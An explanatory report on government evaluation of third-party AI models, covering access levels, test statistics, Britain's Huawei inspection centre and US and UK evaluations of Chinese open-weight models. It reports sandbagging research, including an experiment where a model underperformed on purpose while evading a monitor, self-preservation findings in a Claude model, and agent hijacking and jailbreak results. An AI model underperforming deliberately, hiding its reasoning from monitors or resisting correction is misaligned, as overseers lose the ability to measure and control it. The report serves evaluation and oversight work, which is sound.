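# Can governments evaluate AI systems they did not build, and what should developers disclose to them?

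## What a government has to establish about a system it did not build

In government evaluation of AI, a public body tests and inspects AI systems that the state neither designed nor owns. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Private companies, usually called developers but "providers" in EU law, train these models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI) for this work, the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its Commerce Department, and the European Commission has an AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. When outside testers see anything beyond the public product, it is usually because the developer agreed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts whose terms the public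 rarely sees, and developers with considerable influence over when a test happens, what it covers and what comes out of it.

### Five different questions

"Is this model safe?" is too broad a question for any of these bodies to answer. It can be divided into at least five narrower questions, which require different evidence.

One thing a government has to establish is what the model can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, separates absolute capability (what a model can do under any conditions at all) from contextual capability (what it does under particular ones). A government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons mostly cares about absolute capability, because an attacker will not keep to the conditions the developer had in mind. The natural way to find out what a model can do is to test it by giving it the task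 and seeing whether it succeeds.

A government has to establish how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. A model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so. Tests can measure how often it deceives them in the situations the testers thought of. To estimate how often it does so in ordinary use, a government also needs to know how the developer deploys the model, with which instructions and tools, and what the developer has seen since release.

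A government also has to establish how well the safeguards work, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer puts around a model to prevent misuse. A successful attack proves only that the safeguards can be bypassed in that way. When an attack fails and the tester sees only a refusal, the tester often cannot tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or a filter blocked it. The developer can resolve much of this uncertainty by describing the layers of protection or providing a version of the model without them.

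To establish whether a developer protects its model from theft, a government needs security records, inspections and conversations with staff. Prompting the model will not reveal which employees can copy its weights, the trained parameters that make it up. The same goes for risks from models that a company uses only internally, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies.

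Last, a government has to establish whether the developer's own claims are true. An outsider can rerun a published benchmark and compare scores, but needs the company's records to check whether it tested the version it released, how much computing power went into training, or whether somebody softened an awkward finding. Brundage and colleagues list training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews among the things an auditor should see. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, makes a similar distinction between evaluations that outsiders can run without the developer's cooperation and those that require documentation, data, code and sometimes an account of how the company makes its decisions.

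### Why the developer knows more

The developer chose the training data, saw how earlier versions failed, has the results of its own tests and can see how customers use the product. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or selected customers, and they already withhold some details of safeguards and threats because publishing them would help attackers.

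A government also has to consider developers' incentives. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, cite the tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed evidence that their products were harmful. The comparison applies even if AI developers behave far better, because a company that wants to ship a product on a given date has a reason to narrow its safety review, and nobody outside can see whether it did.

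But the developer's own knowledge is incomplete. Anderljung and colleagues stress that models can behave in a vast number of ways and that their inner workings are hard to understand, so even a conscientious developer will miss important flaws. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release tests by AISI and CAISI have found problems that the developers then fixed. Outside testing can therefore reveal things nobody knew, as well as check what the company reports. It can do neither if the company refuses access, and Anderljung and colleagues write that whoever controls access has a de facto veto over the scrutiny.

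### A test can show an ability but not its absence

If a model breaks into a practice network during a test, the testers know it can, but if it fails, the reason may be either that it lacks the skill or that they tested it badly. They may have written poor prompts, left out a tool it needed, stopped the run too early, or not given it the further training on similar tasks that it needed. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, longer runs or further training. Weak elicitation is the usual cause of a false negative, which is a test result that misses a dangerous capability or behaviour the model has.

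Researchers widely accept that tests give a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that testing harder cannot remove this limit. Every tester, human or machine, can tell some replies apart and not others. A model that draws all the distinctions its tester draws, and knows how the tester sees things, can work out what a weaker model would have answered and give that answer. A weak model cannot imitate a stronger one this way, because it cannot act on a difference it does not perceive. Tests of behaviour can therefore expose a weak model posing as a stronger one, but they cannot detect a perfect imitation of weakness. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated.

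The proof concerns perfect imitation and does not estimate how often real models hold back or how well they do it. Some evidence suggests that they can do it a little. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's safety report on a model from September 2025, researchers told the model to pass for a weaker one on coding tasks while a second model watched for anything suspicious. With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, the model cut its performance by more than a third without attracting much more suspicion. It did no better than its predecessors when the monitor could read the reasoning. The experiment used a toy setting, and the model was only following instructions. Still, models have also become better at recognising tests, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that dangerous capabilities could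 therefore go undetected before release.

### What 300 clean runs prove

For behaviour and safeguards, the question is often how frequently something goes wrong, and a test with no failures puts an upper limit on that rate. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get harmful output and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* attempts in a row producing no harmful output is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *n*. That chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". For 300 attempts, 3/*n* is 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

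After 300 clean runs, a million similar uses could still contain anywhere from zero to about 10,000 failures. A model that fails once in a thousand uses would pass all 300 runs about three times in four. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. Anthropic notes that its own pre-release tests involve far fewer queries than a full deployment, so a model that planted a security hole in one of every million pieces of code would probably do so in real use but never during testing.

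Even the 1% bound depends on two conditions, one of which is that the runs are independent. Often they are not, because test designers tend to write a few dozen templates and vary the wording. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a standard correction. With 25 variants per template and only a slight correlation between them, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 3.4%.

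The second condition, that the tests resemble real use, matters more, because a clean result on one kind of input puts no limit on failures with another kind. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with some 9,000 queries from real users and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test prompts might be closer to what real attackers type, since the queries came from ordinary users, but no large public collection of attacks exists to check against. Medicine has faced this problem for longer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper from 2007, advises reviewers who meet the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, in how many patients, and for how long.

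Clean results are still useful evidence, and Kaur argues against people who think they are worthless. For judging whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 clean prompts are stronger evidence than a single observed failure. For rare and catastrophic failures, the single failure is stronger evidence. A reproduced failure also shows that the model can produce the output, which no number of clean results can show.

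Kaur's most useful advice is about the quality of the test. In Kaur's illustration, an attack procedure succeeds nine times in ten against a dangerous model and one time in ten against an acceptable one. If the dangerous model produces the harm once in a thousand fixed prompts and the acceptable model half as often, one failed attack is as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean answers to such prompts. To know a procedure's success rate, testers have to try it first on a model that definitely has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report the rate.

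### How much access, and for how long

Testers usually need more than a chat window to use better procedures. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides a vocabulary for describing what testers get. It distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time, which announcements of "access" tend to lump together.

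Testers can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, though the outputs may include the model's written reasoning and the model may be a version without its refusals. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets testers retrain the model on data they choose. With white-box access, they can inspect all of the model's internal workings and retrain it towards any objective. The information developers share can cover the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, their own test results and their safeguards, each in minimal, substantial or comprehensive detail. The time allowed for testing ranges from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the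 appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

The main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives. Retraining a model can reveal abilities that prompting does not, and attacks on its internal activity have exposed harmful behaviour that questions and answers missed. Word probabilities let testers estimate a success rate directly, with fewer samples. Charnock and colleagues also expect fewer false alarms, because testers with time and context can rerun a doubtful result. They expect the public to have more trust in findings that did not depend on what the company selected.

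But giving outside testers more access creates security risks and adds costs for developers. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from word probabilities alone. A tester could leak a way around the filters, use an unguarded model to attack somebody, or unintentionally carry know-how from one company to a competitor. Supervising visitors takes up staff time, and a long test can delay a release or examine a version that the developer has since changed. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers accounts that expire, and using non-disclosure agreements and on-site reading rooms. Other industries do these things routinely. The argument seems good for the middle levels of access but is less tested for the deepest. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that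 had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

They combine the three dimensions into three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Matching standard in the EU Code, as Charnock and colleagues read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including written reasoning and versions without refusals or filters | Minimal: for example the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
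| AL2 | Grey-box: adds retraining on the tester's data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Substantial: adds how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: adds all internal activity and retraining towards any objective | Comprehensive: adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

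In their view, AL1 might be enough for a minor update and AL2 for a model with a significant jump in capability. They would reserve AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. The Code can be read in other ways, and the levels are based on what companies have made public about past tests. The levels apply to tests for dangerous capabilities, so a government with full AL3 access would still know little about whether a spy could steal the weights. Brundage and colleagues have a separate scale for audits of whole companies, the AI Assurance Levels, which runs from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

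In practice, access has often fallen short of even the lowest level. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research, an independent non-profit, had a week or less with the model, about a quarter of the AL1 minimum. Anthropic published both sets of findings as preliminary and acknowledged that the testers had supplied them "on fairly short notice". AISI reported that the model acted to preserve itself about half as often as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, but cautioned that its figures compared models and did not indicate rates in normal use. Apollo saw no strategic deception in its tests, but could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

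## Huawei's network equipment: inspection with the source code in hand

British inspectors had years to examine the network equipment of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and could read its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Huawei became a major supplier to British networks after it won work on BT's network upgrade in 2004, and the government wanted assurance that this did not endanger national security. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

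### Who ran the centre

Huawei owned the centre, paid for all of it and employed its staff. But according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, the staff had to be British nationals with the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The managing director until 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The centre's first duty was to satisfy GCHQ, whose National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over the work. The team had 25 people in 2014 and 39 at the end of 2019.

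In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee asked for an urgent review of the centre and a stronger role for GCHQ in supervising it. The Oversight Board followed in 2014. A GCHQ official chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and the other members came from government, Huawei, BT and Vodafone. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concerns, though they did not judge its technical work. The Board's members, including those from Huawei, agreed the annual reports unanimously, so it is hard to dismiss the criticism in them as hostile.

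The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and in 2018 the staff completed 39 product evaluations. They tested some products alone and others in replicas of the operators' networks. From 2012 they sent their findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. They could withhold details of a nationally significant flaw from Huawei while the operators protected themselves, and they did this in 2019.

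### Matching the code to the equipment

Network equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that people can barely read. A program called a compiler produces the binary from source code. An inspector may read flawless source code and still learn nothing about the network if the equipment runs a binary made from different code. The centre therefore tried to establish "binary equivalence".

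To do this, the inspectors need the source code and Huawei's build environment (its compilers, scripts and settings). They build the product themselves in Banbury and compare their binary with the one Huawei released commercially. The two can differ, as long as the inspectors can explain the differences. They then check that British operators have installed that same release. A match proves only that the inspectors read the right code, which may still be bad.

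In a well-run software company this is almost a formality, but at Huawei it took most of a decade. The centre first tried in 2011 and failed. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2018*, every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The inspectors had therefore worked from incomplete code for about six years. During that time, a government review had praised the centre as the best way to keep "complete access" to Huawei's products, code and engineers, and the Board had assured ministers without qualification that the risks were under control.

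The inspectors had the full source code but still could not reproduce the products. They and Huawei's engineers tried to rebuild four pilot products, and the build process did not give repeatable results for any of them. After much work they could rebuild one, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that the British networks did not have.

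The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes mundane causes, including build machines that still held leftovers from earlier jobs and outdated compilers, some of which could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The Board doubted that the exercise was worth continuing until Huawei had redesigned the whole process. The centre had nevertheless verified eight builds by the end of 2019, but the NCSC regarded this as a special project for Britain that Huawei might not keep up. Huawei also multiplied the work by supplying five versions of its 5G base station to four operators.

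*The Strategist*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, argued from this that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the equipment in use. That is a fair reason to doubt any test from those years that found no defects. It is a weaker reason to doubt the defects inspectors did find, because they also examined binaries and working equipment and found many of the defects there.

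### What the inspectors found

The most detailed findings, which the Oversight Board reported in 2019, concern two successive versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, as well as 304 partial copies. Whenever someone found a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and fix all the affected copies. The newer version was an improvement, with six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

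The inspectors also examined how the software on one circuit board, which handled traffic from untrusted sources, copied data in memory. Unsafe copying functions do not check whether the data will fit in the space set aside for it, so an attacker can sometimes send too much and take control of the machine. Huawei's own coding rules prohibited these functions, but in one family, about 11% of the direct calls in the compiled code went to unsafe versions (more than 600, against more than 5,000 to safe ones). In two other families, the shares were 22% and 9%.

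Some lines in the source code redefined a safe function as an unsafe one, so anyone reading the program would see the safe name while the compiler used the unsafe function. The Board suspected that some developers were "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators, and in 2019 it reported significantly more. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and a few badly written components. The worst flaws of 2019 were in broadband equipment, where users could reach them, and operators had to take what the Oversight Board called "extraordinary action". Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but its fix included a new command that switched off other layers of protection.

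The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it knew about, but it could not rule out other defects while it could not match the code to the equipment in use. The Board's report therefore did not confirm that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors, although Guo Ping, the company's rotating chairman, claimed that it did in a statement from Huawei (2019).

### "Limited assurance"

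From 2018 the Board told the government that it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks from Huawei's equipment. It doubted that anybody could manage those risks over the long term, though it stressed that this did not mean British networks had become less safe. In 2018 the main reason was that nobody could confirm that the code the inspectors examined was the code running on the operators' equipment. In 2019 the Board added the poor state of Huawei's engineering and the lack of a credible plan to repair it. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better processes, but the Board recalled similar promises going back to 2012 and wanted to see improvement across several versions of several products before it changed its mind.

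Even limited assurance was possible only because the inspectors knew the equipment's defects so well. The NCSC could tell Huawei what to fix in an emergency, and did so once in 2019. It thought new problems were highly likely in products the inspectors had never examined.

The best argument that the centre worked is that operators received a detailed account of the weaknesses in their own networks and could plan around them. The HCSEC Oversight Board regarded the discoveries as a sign of "the model working properly". Repairs also followed. Many circuit boards in British networks ran an old operating system whose maker was about to end normal support. By the end of 2020, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei and the operators had dealt with about half of these boards, and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life. Huawei also fixed every vulnerability that the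 centre reported that year.

But the Board had also asked the centre to help Huawei improve its engineering, and its record on that is poor. British officials first demanded proper control of the build process in 2010. In 2016 the centre wrote a report on many of the faults described above, and Huawei rejected it. The Board still saw no overall improvement in quality during 2020. The inspectors could find defects and usually get Huawei to fix them, but they had little influence over how it wrote its next product.

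### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020, after the critical reports of 2018 and 2019, the government decided to restrict "high-risk vendors" such as Huawei rather than ban them. It would keep them out of the core of the network and away from sensitive sites but allow them a limited role elsewhere. One condition for Huawei was that the centre continue its work.

On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions so that suppliers anywhere needed an American licence to provide Huawei with chips it had designed, if they made those chips with controlled American technology. The NCSC gave two reasons why its earlier advice no longer held. The centre legally belonged to Huawei's British company, which was under sanctions, so Huawei might be unable to send it new equipment, designs or binaries. Huawei would also have to redesign its products around other chips, perhaps made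 with entirely new tools. The NCSC thought it would be extremely hard to gain confidence in such equipment, and that the centre might not be able to do it.

In the House of Commons debate *UK Telecommunications* (2020) on 14 July, the minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, announced that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove what they had by 2027. He expected this and the January restrictions together to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The Oversight Board had no part in the decision, and when asked what was new since January, Dowden named the sanctions.

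*The UK's New Way on Huawei*, an analysis for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, concluded that the new policy had more to do with the effect of sanctions on supply than with any fundamental rethink of technical security. It is right that sanctions triggered the change, but it gives too little weight to inspection. The NCSC wrote that supply problems alone did not directly affect its strategy for managing the risk. It was worried about losing the ability to check the equipment, and it cited Huawei's engineering record as a reason to doubt that a hurried redesign would be safe. Huawei removed the legal obstacle that November by moving the centre into a separate company outside the sanctions, but the problem of unfamiliar chips and tools remained.

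This reasoning applies much better to new equipment than to equipment already installed. The New Statesman reported the doubts of Alan Woodward, a cyber security professor, who pointed out that the centre had already vetted the installed equipment. Dowden linked the 2027 removal deadline to the concerns of MPs who wanted Huawei out entirely. The purchase ban therefore rested largely on the sanctions and their effect on inspection, while the removal of older equipment seems to have owed more to pressure from Parliament.

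### How far the comparison with AI goes

Testers of AI also need to know that the system they examined is the one the public will use. A developer can change a model, its standing instructions or its filters after the test, and several configurations can share one product name, as Huawei's base stations did. Checking the model itself should be easier than it was in Banbury, because testers can compare two files of weights without rebuilding either.

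AI testers also depend on the company, and the Huawei case shows that this can cause problems even when the company doesn't openly refuse to help. Huawei cooperated and funded the centre, but still sent incomplete code for years. In 2020 it delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, and a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. The inspectors could cope with much of this because they stayed for a decade and could go back to the source. During a visit to Shanghai in 2018, Huawei presented its process for keeping components up to date. The NCSC then chose one component, OpenSSL, and had engineers query the live development database, which showed an unmanageable number of versions. AI evaluators could do similar spot checks on a developer's records, but they have less to bargain with. Huawei wanted to sell into networks over which the British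 government had some control, whereas an AI company can offer its model over the internet without asking anybody.

A trained AI model is harder to inspect than Huawei's source code. People write source code, and programmers broadly agree on which instructions are dangerous, so an inspector can count the unsafe calls and point to the line that needs changing. A model consists of billions of numbers that were set by training. Researchers can interpret parts of it, but they have no list of dangerous numbers to search for, and they can't point to a single number that gives the model the ability to break into a network. Even a government with white-box access would therefore have to rely heavily on testing how the model behaves, and it is difficult to prove through testing that a model lacks an ability.

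Inspectors also cannot rebuild a frontier model to check where it came from. Recompiling a base station's software is routine once the build process is sound, but retraining a large model would cost about as much as training it the first time and would probably produce somewhat different weights. A match between the tested and released files therefore doesn't show whether the developer described the training data truthfully.

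Banbury's methods would work best on the ordinary software around the model. People write the code that controls who can copy the weights, which requests reach the filters and what the company logs, so inspectors can read it as they would a base station's code.

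## DeepSeek and Kimi: testing open-weight models without the developer's help

The US government could evaluate the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, without asking it for anything. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that the company publishes the weights and anyone can download and run them. British inspectors, by contrast, waited years for Huawei to send them its full source code. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 and reported on at least five more Chinese open-weight models over the following year.

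### What CAISI found in 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks), some of them public and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies.

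The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 40%. On a broad test of academic knowledge, V3.1 was about one percentage point behind the leader.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can "hijack" it by planting instructions in something it reads. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick of wording that gets around a model's refusals, R1-0528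 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also measured political censorship. It asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

### Later Chinese models did better

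In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It judged the model the most capable from China at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model was more censored in Chinese than in English, agreeing with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English.

By the following May, CAISI (2026) was measuring the gap in months, and it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from the design of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*). σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 50% when ability matches difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results, then finds when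 American models had the same ability as DeepSeek's. On its scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

A single ability score hides a lot of variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages. The eight-month figure is an average over five subjects that CAISI weighted equally, so a government that cares only about hacking would need a separate estimate.

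CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that another Beijing company, Z.ai, had released in June. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like an American model released six months earlier, but in hacking it matched one only four months older. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, although CAISI's automated search for new attacks had more success against it than against closed American models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known software flaw without stating a malicious purpose.

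### What downloading the weights allows

For the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly. Nobody could cut the testing short or withdraw the model, and other testers could repeat the work on the same weights. AISI also tested GLM-5.2. Japan's AI safety institute tested the model's successor, GLM-5.3, and according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) found it more than twice as capable of writing attack code as GLM-5.2.

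AISI and CAISI could run fewer tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 because they tested it in July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights. The way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of hacking tests, according to the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their overall estimate came from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, in which a model must build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but CAISI had given it 21% on the same benchmark earlier in July, so differences of a few points mean little.

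Having a model's weights gives a government white-box access, so it can retrain the model and inspect its internals without the developer's permission. CAISI used little of this access for its GLM-5.2 report. It tested the model by prompting, left the built-in refusals in place, and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

AISI acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its set-up probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to them. Even small adjustments can raise scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% higher when CAISI used a short prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics.

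Giving every model the same computing budget can also make a cheap model look less dangerous than it is. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, in each attempt to break into a simulated company network. At list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Extra attempts might not help a model that always gets stuck at the same step, but a threat assessment should compare models at equal cost as well as at equal token limits.

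### What the weights leave out

The weights do not show what the developer trained the model on. NVIDIA's description of *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists how Moonshot collected and labelled its training data as "Undisclosed". Without the data, a government cannot check whether the developer trained the model on the answers to a public benchmark. It also cannot rule out that somebody trained the model to misbehave in rare circumstances that no tester has thought of.

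The weights also don't come with the developer's own test results. Z.ai published scores for coding and mathematics, but CAISI found none for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so it could not compare its own results in those areas with Z.ai's.

Many people use these models through the company's app or online service, which may behave differently from the downloaded weights. CAISI did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services for the GLM-5.2 report and warned that they might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. It also had to infer which numerical format Z.ai uses to serve the model. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleges that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China. Running the weights on an American server cannot show whether this is true. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media,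 sensibly tested DeepSeek R1 on its own computers, on Hugging Face's servers and in DeepSeek's interface.

Finding out who uses a model takes a different kind of investigation. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with millions of customers. For a joint investigation with the Select Committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. It still concluded that much of the use of Chinese models in America was hard to track, partly because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

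Testing also usually starts too late to prevent a release. By the time a government can download the weights, everyone else can too, and the developer cannot recall them. Z.ai conceded this about GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Did politics shape the comparison?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation in openly political terms, saying it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, wants American companies to win this market, so CAISI's choices in the evaluation deserve a close look.

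The cost comparison is the easiest to question. CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, based on one American model that achieved similar results for 35% less. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini, which is small and cheap. CAISI reasoned that it should match models by performance, not size, which is reasonable for a buyer who cares only about results. But CAISI's claim would mislead a buyer who wants to run a model privately, since GPT-5 mini can't be downloaded.

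CAISI's conclusions also depend on its choice of the best American model as the yardstick. In the scores it published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of eight benchmarks and lost on the two hacking ones. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven. CAISI could have used the same data to announce that China led in open-weight models.

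The security comparison has a similar problem, at least in the GLM-5.2 report. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models with no added filters, reasoning that anyone who downloads the weights gets them without added filters. This is the right test of what a downloader gets, but a weaker measure of how carefully each company trained its model to refuse.

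A censorship test that counts only Chinese Communist Party narratives cannot detect an American bias. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, complained on its blog that CAISI had not specified the narratives or how it judged accuracy, but CAISI's later report on Kimi refers readers to a methods section on censorship in the DeepSeek evaluation. China Media Project makes a more serious criticism of such tests in general. It argues that asking about forbidden subjects misses subtler "guidance", such as surrounding unwelcome facts with many preferred ones. If that is right, CAISI's figures would be too low.

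CAISI later produced results unwelcome to American companies, which is the best evidence that it did not rig its method. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and in July it reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks for the V4 Pro evaluation, two of which were not public, before seeing the scores. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model had matched American ones only two months older. CAISI also disclosed that GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks three times by finding the answers online. The set has 40 tasks, so this could explain at most 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33-point lead over DeepSeek V3.1. The measurements therefore seem sound, and the political slant is mostly in which comparisons made the headlines.

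### What other testers found

Independent results mostly agree with CAISI's on security. The security company Enkrypt AI tested R1 months before CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, and its main result is the title of the Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content*. Enkrypt sells protection against such problems, so it had an interest in finding them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a similar interest in finding problems.

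Testers disagree more about capability. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K2 Thinking second worldwide, just behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). CAISI placed it below even the older Claude Opus 4 on hacking and software engineering, though CAISI's own scores show Kimi ahead of Opus 4 in mathematics. Much of the disagreement seems to come from which tasks the testers counted.

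Estimates of how far open models trail the closed frontier are closer together:

| Open-weight model | Tester | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 months overall |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 5 months on short hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 months on short hacking tasks, nearly 7 on a simulated network |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months in hacking |

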